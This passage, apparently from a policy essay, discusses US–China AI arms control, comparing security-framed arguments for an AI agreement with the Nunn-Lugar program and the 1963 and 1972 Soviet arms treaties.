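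GCSP's Greminger supports a broader proposal, the Strategic Foresight Group's Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk. Governments would agree on definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together, without heavy regulation. Common definitions would help the channel that Washington and Beijing have set up for AI incidents, because it is unclear what counts as an incident. But the compact is a weak model for arms control because it would not limit how powerful AI could become. Hawks would therefore have little to fear from it and little reason to demand anything in return.

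### Security arguments, racing and secrecy

Critics worry that security framing defeats its own purpose, because people who hear that AI threatens the country may conclude that the country must build it first and keep it secret. Trump's remark about winning the race is an example of the first conclusion. Greminger finds such rhetoric alarming, and Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military benefits when its rival is already insecure. A hawk who tells the Senate that superintelligence would let China dominate the world also implies to Beijing that the United States could use it the same way. Leaders act on what they believe about a technology, even if they are wrong. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Perry World House's collection, warns that a government might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent.

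If officials classified more of what they knew about AI, senators would depend more on colleagues with access, and a hawk's endorsement would carry more weight. But fewer outside scientists could check whether the hawk was right, and China would have less evidence that the United States was keeping its side of an agreement.

The best reply is that Nunn and Lugar sold their program as defense, and it produced two decades of cooperation with Russia.

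But the two senators were warning about weapons that Moscow might lose control of. Soviet officials feared the same thing, and building more American missiles would not have helped. In 1963 and 1972, hawks worried about falling behind a strong Soviet Union, and they demanded more underground tests and new weapons in return for their support. Security arguments led to cooperation in all three years, but the arms race slowed less when those arguments were about the rival's strength.

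Both kinds of warning can be made about AI. Terrorists might steal a model, or its makers might lose control of it, and either would endanger China too. China might also get ahead, the danger Mike Johnson and Brian Mast emphasize. Nunn's argument was easier to make in 1991 because few people still expected the Soviet Union to win. Supporters of an AI agreement have to make it about a country that many senators think could win, so they would do better to cite cases like the Hugging Face incident, which a bigger lead over China would not have prevented.
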